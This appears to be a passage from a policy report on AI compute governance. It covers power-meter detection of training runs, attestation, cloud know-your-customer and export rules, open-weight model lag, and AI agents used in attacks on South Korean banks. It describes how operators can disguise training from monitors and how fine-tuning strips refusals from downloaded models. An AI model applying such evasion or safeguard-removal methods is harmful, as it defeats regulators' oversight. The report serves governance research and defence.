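These percentages can understate the remaining owners' importance. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the world had computing power equivalent to more than 15 million H100s by January 2026. The 29% outside the five largest owners would amount to more than 4 million H100s, enough for over 400 simultaneous runs of 10,000 chips each. Much of this capacity may be in clusters too small or too scattered for such a run. Even so, Seferis and Fist's assumption of fewer than ten capable providers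 looks doubtful for runs just above the European threshold, though it is more plausible for the very largest models.

A provider also cannot assume that every large customer is a well-known AI laboratory. Epoch AI finds that less than half of AI computing power probably goes to the leading developers, although their share may grow considerably within a few years.

### Developers that own their data centres

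A compute provider's reports are a useful check on a developer only if the provider is independent of it. When one company is both, it has to report on itself. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI divisions mostly use their parent companies' chips, and xAI also owns chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly interested in buying some of their own.

A separate provider may also have reasons to ignore what it sees. Amazon, for example, has invested in Anthropic and rents chips to it. Heim and colleagues warn that close partners have an unusually strong incentive to collude on false reports because both profit from rapid progress. They suggest outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and possibly licences for compute providers, which a government could withdraw. A register of chip sales would help inspectors learn how many chips a company should have.

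Who owns the machines also affects how far a regulator can trust the measurements. A customer who rents machines controls its own software but not the system that reads the chips' counters. The owner of a data centre controls both, and could send the regulator old readings from a permitted job while running a forbidden one. Rahman and Tajdari's results would not hold for such an owner unless the hardware prevented it from tampering with the readings.

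A regulator could instead attach its own sensors. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. They then tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the others. It caught at least 99% of cases for three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% for the fourth, in which small updates to the model alternated with long stretches of inference. Adding a rule to detect the brief drop in power during an update raised this to at least 98%.

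Putting a probe on every chip would require extensive access to the building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studies a simpler arrangement, a single meter on the power supply of a whole facility. The method searches the meter's readings for the roughly once-a-second rhythm of training and tracks it as it speeds up or slows down. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

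Only one of eight disguises worked well against this method. In it, the operator varied the amount of work in each training step so much that no steady rhythm remained, which hid up to 73% of five-minute recordings. But a day contains 288 such recordings, and over a day the method caught at least 87% of the runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run.

The disguise did not slow the chips, but it made the model learn less efficiently. In small experiments, the operator needed 93 to 267% more computation to get an equally good model. If that penalty also applied to large models, hiding the 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP run would increase its computation to between 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The operator would need many more chips or much more time, and either would make the project more noticeable in other ways.

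Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre, so their detection rates depend on how realistic the simulation is. Other equipment whose power use repeats in a similar pattern can also set off the detector, so an inspector would still have to find out what caused the pattern the meter recorded.

### Proving facts without revealing data

Some rules depend on details that a provider cannot learn from power meters and invoices, such as which data a developer used or whether it ran a required safety test. The provider could check by reading the customer's files, but Heim and colleagues consider this unacceptable and propose *confidential computing* instead.

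In confidential computing, a chip processes data inside a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area that even the machine's owner cannot look into. Nvidia's H100 and many Intel and AMD processors have one. This protection keeps a customer's model secret from the provider, and from a government that orders the provider to hand the model over. The provider can still see how many chips the customer uses and for how many hours, so it can estimate the size of the job.

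The same hardware can provide evidence of which program it has loaded, through a process called *attestation*. The chip calculates a short digital fingerprint of the program and signs it with a secret key stored in the hardware. A regulator checks the signature to confirm that it came from a genuine chip, then compares the fingerprint with that of an approved program. If the approved program runs a safety test and releases only the score, the regulator can trust the score without seeing the model. The same approach could show whether a developer used a particular dataset.

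Attestation could also make chip readings trustworthy in a data centre that the developer owns. According to Rahman and Tajdari, the owner must be unable to alter the readings at their source, the chip must sign them so that nobody can substitute others on the way to the regulator, and the monitoring software must be verified so that the owner cannot replace it with a version that labels all activity as inference. Each report should also include a fresh random number from the regulator, so that the owner cannot resend an old one.

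These proofs cover only what happens on the chips that produce them. A developer could prove that it ran a harmless job in one building while training a forbidden model in another, so a regulator would still need to know where the chips are. Anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could forge its proofs. Techniques for proving facts about training data are also immature. Heim and colleagues describe one that still requires the developer to show sensitive data to the verifier.

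The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would require countries to install purpose-built verification hardware and set up a data centre that all sides have checked, where they could analyse sensitive information without revealing it to each other.

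## Know-your-customer rules for cloud computing

Measurements of a customer's chips help a government only if somebody knows who the customer is. American law still has no general requirement that cloud companies verify their customers. Since November 2026, however, export rules have required overseas data centres to find out whether their larger customers belong to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. These rules cover part of what researchers proposed in 2023, but leave out American customers and anyone who rents only a few chips.

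### Egan and Heim's proposal

Egan and Heim wanted the US government to require compute providers to run KYC checks. Banks must identify everyone who opens an account, however little money they deposit, but compute providers would check only customers whose total computation exceeded a threshold. The threshold would be set high enough to cover developers of the most capable models and exempt almost everyone else. The government would revise it regularly with the industry's help as training became more efficient.

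Above the threshold, a provider would have to collect information about the customer, look for signs of fraud, keep records and report any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile. The government would write these profiles, so the provider would not have to decide which customers were dangerous. The government could also tell providers to refuse particular customers, such as companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that face special export restrictions.

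The scheme would need specialist staff at the Commerce Department to design and enforce it. It would also need guidance on antitrust law, because competing cloud companies may hesitate to share information about their customers, even to detect a training run split across their services.

The proposal covers model development, and Egan and Heim left large-scale inference for later work. A criminal who rents eight chips for a weekend to run a downloaded model would use far less compute than any threshold designed to catch frontier training.

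Egan and Heim also opposed a complete ban on renting chips to Chinese customers. They expected a ban to be hard to enforce, to cost American cloud companies business, and to make China concentrate on its own chips or find other suppliers. They preferred renting chips to selling them because a provider can shut a customer off, but a provider that does not know its customer is Chinese has no reason to do so.

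### The rule proposed in January 2024

The Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers in January 2024. The law firm DWT traces the proposal to two executive orders. President Trump's January 2021 order, a response to foreign hackers' use of American servers, required the department to propose identity checks for foreign customers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from 2023, added identity checks by foreign resellers and reports on the training of AI models.

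The rule would have covered every American person or company that offers IaaS, whether customers share a machine or have whole machines to themselves. It had no minimum size like Egan and Heim's threshold, although Commerce could exempt providers that followed good security practices.

Each provider would have needed a written programme for finding out whether its customers' beneficial owners were American. For foreign customers, it would have had to collect at least a name, an address, the means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and the IP addresses used to reach the account, and then verify the customer's identity. Only foreign customers would have faced the full check, but the provider would have had to ask every customer for some information to find out who was foreign.

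The training reports had a narrower scope. A provider would have had to tell Commerce when it knew that a transaction with a foreign person could result in the training of a large AI model useful for malicious cyber activity, such as finding software vulnerabilities or tricking people into revealing passwords. Training by American customers was not covered. Commerce planned to define the technical conditions separately. The report would have identified the customer and disclosed the training run. A foreign customer that rented chips for weather forecasting and later switched to training such a model would also have triggered a report.

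The rules would have been hardest to enforce on foreign resellers. An American cloud company might sell capacity to a reseller in Dubai, which rents it to a laboratory in a third country. The American company has a contract with the reseller and may never hear of the laboratory. Under the proposal, the reseller would have run its own customer identification programme, and the American company would have been responsible for the reseller's compliance. The Commerce Department had no direct way to punish the reseller, but the American company might have had to stop doing business with it.

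Providers would also have reported each year how often they had failed to verify a foreign customer and how often they had refused to open an account. These figures could help a regulator spot a provider that never refuses anyone, though few refusals might also mean that the provider's customers were honest.

The maximum civil penalty was $250,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. If a customer rented 10,000 chips for 90 days at $2 per chip-hour, the bill would be $43.2 million and the penalty could reach $86.4 million. Wilful violations could bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

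Comments on the proposal closed in April 2024. Executive Order 14110, which called for the training reports and the reseller checks, was revoked in January 2025. The basic identity checks had a separate basis in Trump's 2021 order, but CNAS noted that they were still not binding by 2026.

### Why renting a chip was not exporting it

Export law traditionally controls the movement of items, but renting a chip through the cloud does not move it. A customer in Shanghai can send data to an H100 in Malaysia and receive the results, while shipping the same chip to Shanghai would require a licence.

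The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls at the Commerce Department, adopted this reasoning before modern AI existed. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a January 2009 BIS advisory opinion placed cloud and grid computing outside the bureau's regulations, and BIS confirmed this view in 2014. BIS reasoned similarly about software: letting a foreigner use a program on an American server was not an export if the foreigner could not download it.

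This interpretation mattered little until chips became the main target of American controls on China. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers reports that China rents the equivalent of 670,000 H100s. If the reports are right, renting would raise China's access to advanced AI computing power by about 60% in 2026, which implies a little over 1.1 million H100 equivalents from other sources. So much rented capacity weakens Egan and Heim's case for allowing Chinese customers to rent, because nobody had set up the monitoring that was supposed to accompany the rentals.

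### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would settle the question by adding remote access to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS most of its powers. BIS could then require licences for renting out a controlled chip and punish violations, as it does for exports. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

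The bill would not ban any rental by itself, and the House text, printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), contains no KYC requirement. But the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) told Congress in a coalition letter that the Act would require American providers to introduce KYC controls. A licensing rule might have that effect in practice, because a provider has to know its customers to tell which of them need a licence, but BIS would have to write such a rule first.

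The House and Senate versions would give BIS very different powers.

| | House bill (H.R. 2683) | Senate bill (S. 3519) |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| Items | Anything subject to the 2018 law | Items on the Commerce Control List |
| Kind of access | Any network connection, including cloud services | IaaS only |
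| Condition | The Commerce Secretary finds that use of the item could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy | The Commerce Secretary must also make a finding |

During the debate, Representative Michael Baumgartner, who supported the bill, said the House text defined remote access as access by people from the four countries in the Senate version. But the printed House text has no such list and covers any "foreign person".

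IAPS considers the Senate version too narrow. That version would cover a Chinese laboratory that rents bare machines and installs its own software, but not one that trains a model on a managed platform, where the cloud company also supplies the software. IAPS would extend coverage to managed platforms, including services for training, fine-tuning or running AI models.

The House version appears to go further and cover finished software that people use over the internet. BIS could then require licences for foreigners to use an American AI model, even though they never control a chip. IAPS does not think Congress must exclude this power, but wants Congress to define the power's limits instead of leaving the government to stretch older laws.

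After the House vote, the Act went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to *Remote Access Security Act* on the unofficial tracker Congress.wiki. Supporters also tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. FDD Action's coalition asked for this in June, and the Act's sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, submitted its text to the House Rules Committee as an amendment, apparently to that bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of the defence bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). Congress was still reconciling the two versions that month, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) shows.

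### The export rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted before Congress did. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19. The rule makes the export of a chip depend on who will rent it, without defining the rental itself as an export.

An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide significant computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered there. A data centre that already has the chips needs a licence if it starts serving such a customer. BIS decides each application individually. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that shops and social networks use to choose what to show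 people.

*Significant* means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000. The threshold is therefore

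12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s.

At 40% utilisation, 750 of these chips would take about 13 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the rule will cover customers much too small to train a leading model quickly. It may also cover many customers that only run models, because BIS measures the size of the rented cluster rather than the size of a training run.

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to a group of linked ones that share resources and operate as one. A customer that rented 700 H100s from each of fifteen unrelated companies would have 10,500 chips and might stay below the threshold at each company. BIS could argue that a joint training run links the data centres, but it would first have to discover the run.

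BIS now requires data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, including checks on whether anyone in the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls them. In export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a company cannot protect itself by deliberately asking no questions. This is a form of KYC, but its purpose differs from that of the 2024 proposal. A data centre must find out whether a customer has a Chinese parent company, but not whether a Brazilian or American customer is a criminal.

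Data centres already serving such customers on a significant scale have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". It is therefore too early to know how many customers the data centres will identify or how many licences BIS will refuse.

BIS also requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, gives the example of Megaspeed, a company that American policymakers are now investigating. Nvidia reportedly agreed to sell it $12 billion of chips, some of which may have gone to China. Checking the identity of a data centre's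 tenants, however thoroughly, does not help if the buyer has moved the chips to another country.

### What the rule leaves to Congress

The Remote Access Security Act, a House bill, would let BIS directly control rentals that the new rule appears to miss. The rule applies to chips that someone exports or transfers abroad, but chips that a Chinese company rents in Virginia never leave the United States. Wiley describes the rule as narrowing the old exemption for remote access without abolishing it.

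A new law would also strengthen BIS's legal authority. FDD Action (2026) argued in June that BIS had no authority to require a licence for remote access, and Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's assertions about existing data centres contestable. BIS clearly has power over the shipment of a chip, but the rule treats a change of use as the event that requires a licence. BIS's authority looks weaker there, because when a data centre in Malaysia replaces one tenant with another, the chip stays in place and keeps the same owner.

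In June, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar also introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to the news agency IANS in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). The bill would suit providers that already have suspicions and want to share them, but it would do little about those that prefer not to look for misuse, particularly when the customer's contract is worth tens of millions of dollars.

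### How well KYC works in banking

Banks have worked under similar rules for half a century, and the results are poor if the aim is to take criminals' money. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1% of the criminal proceeds laundered through the financial system. Ronald Pol, a researcher on money laundering, calculated in 2020 that anti-laundering policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances and costs more than a hundred times what authorities recover.

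These figures are rough, because nobody knows how much money criminals launder. They also measure the whole anti-laundering system, not just identity checks, and they don't count the people whom the checks deter or the prosecutions that rely on bank records. But they are a reason not to assume that a compute provider will stop most dangerous customers just because it has a compliance department.

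Shell companies are a large part of the problem. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and emailed thousands of firms around the world that set up companies. In 2012 they reported that 48% of the replies contained no request for proper identification and 22% contained no request for any identification. A person who buys a shell company can give a bank genuine registration papers that do not reveal who is in charge, so the bank can verify the company without learning who controls it.

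A compute provider would face the same difficulty. Suppose a Chinese laboratory pays a Malaysian citizen to own a Malaysian company on its behalf. A search of the corporate register would find no parent company in China. The provider would have to notice that a new firm with three employees can afford 5,000 chips, or ask where the money comes from. The 2024 proposal included the source of payment partly for this reason, but the laboratory could pay through a second shell company.

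A criminal can use a stolen identity instead of hiding behind a company. The documents then match a real person with a clean record. This method suits small accounts that customers open online in minutes. It is less promising for someone who wants 10,000 chips, because a contract worth $43 million usually involves negotiations, credit checks and engineers from both companies. The impostor would have to keep up the deception for months.

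Large training runs are easier to protect with know-your-customer (KYC) rules than bank accounts are. A bank has millions of customers and can lose track of money within minutes, whereas a cloud provider has few customers running jobs this large, and each occupies its machines for weeks. If the provider discovers the customer's real owner halfway through, it can still stop the run, although the customer may already have copied the partly trained model.

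These advantages do not apply to small customers. Someone who wants to run an existing model for fraud or hacking may need only a few chips, and thousands of providers and resellers rent them out. Checking all those accounts would be as expensive and error-prone as customer checks are in banking, and a criminal could try the same stolen passport with one provider after another.

### The costs to cloud companies

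A cloud company can reasonably object that it would bear these costs for very few dangerous customers. Commerce replied in 2024 that many providers already collected most of the required information, though it also asked them what the new programmes would cost. Egan and Heim's threshold is a better answer for AI training because it exempts ordinary customers. But the threshold would not have served the original purpose of the 2024 rule, because a foreign hacker may need only one rented server.

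Loss of business is a more serious concern. If only American providers vet their customers, both customers with something to hide and honest customers who dislike paperwork can rent elsewhere. Egan and Heim acknowledged this and wanted other countries to adopt similar rules, but they thought the United States could begin alone because of its large share of cloud computing and its influence over the chip supply chain.

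Other large jurisdictions have not adopted a close equivalent. The EU's AI Act places duties on those who develop, supply and use AI systems, but does not require compute providers to verify who rents their chips. China's Cybersecurity Law requires companies to obtain users' real identities for services such as internet access and online publishing. It applies to individuals regardless of how much computing power they use, and foreign governments receive no information from it.

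The November rule deals with foreign competition differently, by requiring data centres abroad to investigate their customers if they want advanced American chips, whatever their own country's law requires. BIS has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter controls on chips. This leverage lasts only as long as data centres have no good alternative to American technology. A provider that uses only Chinese chips would not need a licence from BIS. Egan and Heim's warning that strict controls would make China concentrate on its own supply also applies to the new rule.

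Providers also cannot be sure how far down a chain of customers they must look. An overseas data centre may rent machines to a reseller, which rents them to an app company with a Chinese parent. The rule covers indirect access, so the data centre cannot check only the reseller. Its contract could require the reseller to disclose its large customers and allow audits. A reputable reseller might accept those terms, but the data centre could then try to win those customers for itself. An independent auditor could check the list without showing it to the data centre, but everyone would then have to trust the auditor as well.

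## Open-weight models: use that no developer can observe

Even perfect customer checks would miss someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own machine, because no developer or compute provider handles the requests. The best open-weight model trails the closed ones by about three months on one general index, and estimates of the lag in cybersecurity range from four to seven months. But the most capable open models need far more memory than a home computer has, so much of their use still passes through companies that could monitor it.

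### What the developer gives up

Once a developer has published a model's parameters, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without an account or an internet connection. The developer doesn't receive the prompts, so it has no logs to search, nothing for its classifiers to screen and no users to suspend. It also can't fix a newly discovered jailbreak in every copy at once. Anthropic can update its classifiers to protect everyone who uses Claude through its service. Moonshot AI can publish an improved version of a Kimi model, but people can keep using the old one.

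The safeguards that remain in a downloaded model are weak. The developer of a closed model trains it to refuse dangerous requests and also runs classifiers that check prompts and answers. A downloaded model comes with only the trained refusals, and users can remove those by *fine-tuning*, or training the model further on a small set of examples. This works because refusal training mostly changes how a model responds to dangerous questions and leaves much of its knowledge in place. Fine-tuning takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in the original training, so a compute provider that looks for very large jobs would not notice it. Once one person publishes the altered copy, others can use it without doing any fine-tuning themselves.

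Ansari treats people who fine-tune a model as a separate kind of adversary, and concludes that they can remove the model's built-in safeguards but not necessarily the controls that a platform runs outside it. A company that hosts an altered model can still screen the traffic with its own classifier, so how much anyone can observe depends on where the model runs.

| Where the open-weight model runs | Who can read the prompts, apart from the user | Who can cut the user off |
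|---|---|---|
| On a commercial host's service | The host | The host |
| On chips rented from a compute provider | Normally nobody | The compute provider |
| On the user's own machines | Nobody | Nobody |

### How far open models lag

Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching an ability and an open-weight model matching it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures it with the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counts back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high.

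| Open-weight model | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

An open model's lag is smallest on the day of its release and grows by a day every day until a better open model replaces it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open model, was 93 days behind by December 3 and will be more than 150 days behind by the end of January 2027 if no open model overtakes it. Amazon Ergo, the strongest American open model, was 177 days behind.

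These figures show no steady trend. Llama 3.1, from 2024, was closer to the leading closed models than Kimi K3 was two years later. Open models seem to have done much of their catching up by the end of 2024. On a composite of four tests by SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, Llama 2 scored 39.9 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and open models did not close that gap until July 2024. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 had almost matched GPT-4o, with 94.1 against 95.5.

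On Epoch AI's index, open models have similarly lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. This lag amounts to 8 points, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points, so open models have not been gaining on this measure. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports the same four-month figure from Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser.

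The real lag may be longer than general indexes suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. This is probably because some open models were trained on the public questions or very similar ones. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached a given score earlier with models they had not released.

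Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI safety institute found the best open models to be four to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a lag of six to seven months in October.

A model's ability in biology is harder to measure, because its answers to written questions do not show whether it could guide a novice through laboratory work, where a failed experiment may have a dozen possible causes. The general figures are only a rough guide to how soon an open model would match a closed one's knowledge of pathogens, and they don't measure how much that knowledge would help.

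For an attacker, the lag may be shorter than any of these estimates. Anthropic's safeguards limit ordinary users of Fable 5.1 to about the level of Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, so an attacker who cannot pass the vetting for fuller access might find an open model more useful.

A model's lag behind closed models also doesn't show whether it is good enough for a particular crime. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in its source code before users receive them, which gives attackers a chance to work out the flaws. Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, could turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks would need only one click from the victim. A closed model could have done the same work months earlier, but that makes little difference to Firefox's users.

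### Falling costs

The capability lag determines when an open model can first do a task. Cost determines how many people can then afford to use it that way. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If a task costs C today, the same performance would cost

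C ÷ 13<sup>t</sup>

after t years. At that rate, the $1,000 Firefox attack would cost about $77 after one year and $6 after two. A criminal who could afford one attempt now could then afford more than 150.

The rate of decline varies widely around the average. In Epoch AI's own example, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents a question less than 18 months later. That is a 750-fold fall, whereas a steady 13-fold yearly fall would have reduced the cost about 47-fold. The cost of hacking could also fall more slowly than the average, since a long attack needs many steps in a row to succeed.

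The best open models are not always cheap, either. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, which is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. The larger savings come later, when a smaller model can do the same job.

### The hardware and the companies that host it

Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Amazon Ergo has 1.1 trillion, of which it uses 55 billion to process each token. This design saves computation but not memory, because the model may need a different set of parameters for the next token and has to keep all of them ready. If each parameter takes up half a byte, a common way to compress a model for use, Ergo needs

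1.1 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.5 bytes = 550 gigabytes.

An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the parameters alone fill seven chips. A standard server has eight, which leaves some room for users' conversations. Kimi K3's parameters would fill 18. The graphics card in a good home computer has perhaps 24 or 32 gigabytes.

Few hobbyists own such a server, but renting one is easy. At $2 per chip-hour, eight H100s cost $16 an hour. The November export rule starts to apply to Chinese customers of foreign data centres at 750 chips, and eight is about 1% of that. The compute provider would have no reason to single out a customer renting so few.

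Smaller models fit on ordinary computers and improve every year. Ansari cites this as one reason control over data centres covers less of AI than it used to. However, the fall in prices exaggerates the speed of this change, because a commercial host can make each answer cheaper by processing many customers' requests together on the same chips. A person running a model alone at home gets no such saving.

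That advantage keeps many users of open models on commercial hosts. The host Fireworks processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, according to SemiAnalysis, enough for 40 million people to use a million each. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* predicts that open models will gain a larger share of the API market for repetitive tasks, such as routine office work. Nobody knows what share of all open-model use runs on hosts, because private use leaves no record with anyone else. Download counts are a poor measure of use, since a downloaded copy may serve a whole company or never be run.

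Hosts can read the prompts and answers in this traffic, and they can use probes because they run the model themselves. Monitoring is commercially difficult, though, because any host can offer the same open-weight model, and a customer who dislikes one host's monitoring can get identical answers from another. Claude's customers would have to give up the model to avoid monitoring, since only Anthropic and its cloud partners can offer it.

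### The attacks on South Korean banks

In late September and early October 2026, an attacker used AI agents to break into South Korean banks. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the breaches exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions. The stolen records included names, telephone numbers, incomes and borrowing histories. The article describes the breaches as the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector.

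On October 7, the security firm CrowdStrike announced in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* that it had identified infrastructure associated with a campaign against South Korean banks. ARTEX is a Chinese open-source program that directs a language model to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports CrowdStrike's finding that the attacker's copy of ARTEX relied mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 in sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

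Claude Code can work with other companies' models, so a saved session does not prove that a Claude model answered, although many headlines reported that the hacker had used Claude. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) points out that the published account does not establish which model the attacker used in the remaining sessions. In one Claude Code request, the attacker asked for help finding Korean Telegram groups that trade in stolen data.

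DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, but the attacker probably used a hosted model rather than running one privately. Bot Mutiny reports that CrowdStrike thinks the attacker reached DeepSeek through a reseller. If so, at least one company handled the requests and could have examined them. The attacks are better evidence of missing or ineffective monitoring at an intermediary than of the danger of private use.

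CrowdStrike found its clues to the attacker's identity on the attacker's own servers. It linked all the attacks to one IP address, where it found ARTEX and a folder that anyone could open. A file in the folder contained Chinese-language instructions for the model and mentioned a second address, in Hong Kong. The server at that address had more open folders, which contained saved Claude Code sessions. In one session, the user had asked for a résumé for a security researcher and supplied an age, a university and a home city in southern China.

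The résumé is a lead but does not establish who the attacker was. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) notes that the user first entered a birth date that would make them 19 and later gave their age as 26, and that nobody had verified the details. By then, police had linked 28 IP addresses to the attacks and found that most were used to hide the attacker's real traces. CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. Investigators would have had much less evidence if the attacker had locked the folders.

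It is also unclear how much the models contributed. CrowdStrike says that AI tools let one attacker carry out several intrusions in a short time. But according to *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026), the firm believes that poor security at the banks made the attacks possible. Better defences would have helped no matter which model the attacker chose or who was monitoring it.

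ARTEX's developer responded by withdrawing the program. The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026) reported that the developer, who had intended ARTEX for security testing, said there would be no more public versions or support, and that the program's page on the code-sharing site GitHub had disappeared. Less than two weeks later, the Korean-language article *원본 막아도 복제·변종 50개 확산* (최, 2026) reported at least 50 copies and variants, including a version in Korean. A trillion-parameter model is harder to store and share than a small program, but its developer would be no more able to recall it.

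### Reducing the danger before release

A developer cannot revoke a published model, so its best chance to limit misuse comes before publication. One method is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it and the protection does not rely on refusals, which users can remove. Moonshot left material on cyberattacks out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) gives the results on a hacking test.

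| Model | Score on the hacking test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the filtering | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |

The filtering doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still scored well over twice as high as its predecessor. Hacking depends on general coding skill, which Moonshot could not remove without making the model much less useful to programmers. Filtering may work better in biology, where the most dangerous knowledge is more specialised and most customers don't need it. In either field, a determined user can fine-tune the model on the missing material if they know what to look for and can find it. This is harder than removing a refusal, because the user has to supply knowledge the model lacks.

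A staged release gives the developer time to observe how a model is used before the weights are public. Willison reports that Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own API on October 23 and promised the weights by November 4. Moonshot met that date. During those twelve days, Moonshot or an approved partner could monitor every request to the new model. A developer can use this time to look for misuse, let outsiders test the model and warn the makers of vulnerable software. Twelve days is very little time for this, because banks and hospitals can take months to install a security update. An attacker who knows the release date can also wait for the weights. The delay also lets the developer sell access before other hosts can compete.

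Hugging Face and other sites that distribute models could themselves verify who downloads the most capable ones, decline to host copies altered to remove refusals, and keep records for investigators. Ansari includes model marketplaces among the businesses through which governments might oversee inference. These rules would stop casual users from stumbling on an altered model. They would do less against anyone prepared to search elsewhere, as the surviving copies of ARTEX show, and a record of the first download does not show who received the file next.

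### The case for open release

Many honest users want the same features that make open-weight models hard to monitor. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers does not have to trust a developer's promise to delete patients' records, or accept an exception that lets reviewers read flagged conversations. No company can suspend the hospital's access by mistake, raise the price or retire a model that its staff have spent a year testing. Semafor mentions that users can modify open models for particular needs and easily work on them with others. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, stresses the enormous savings once an open model can do a task, but acknowledges that many people still pay for the most intelligent closed models.

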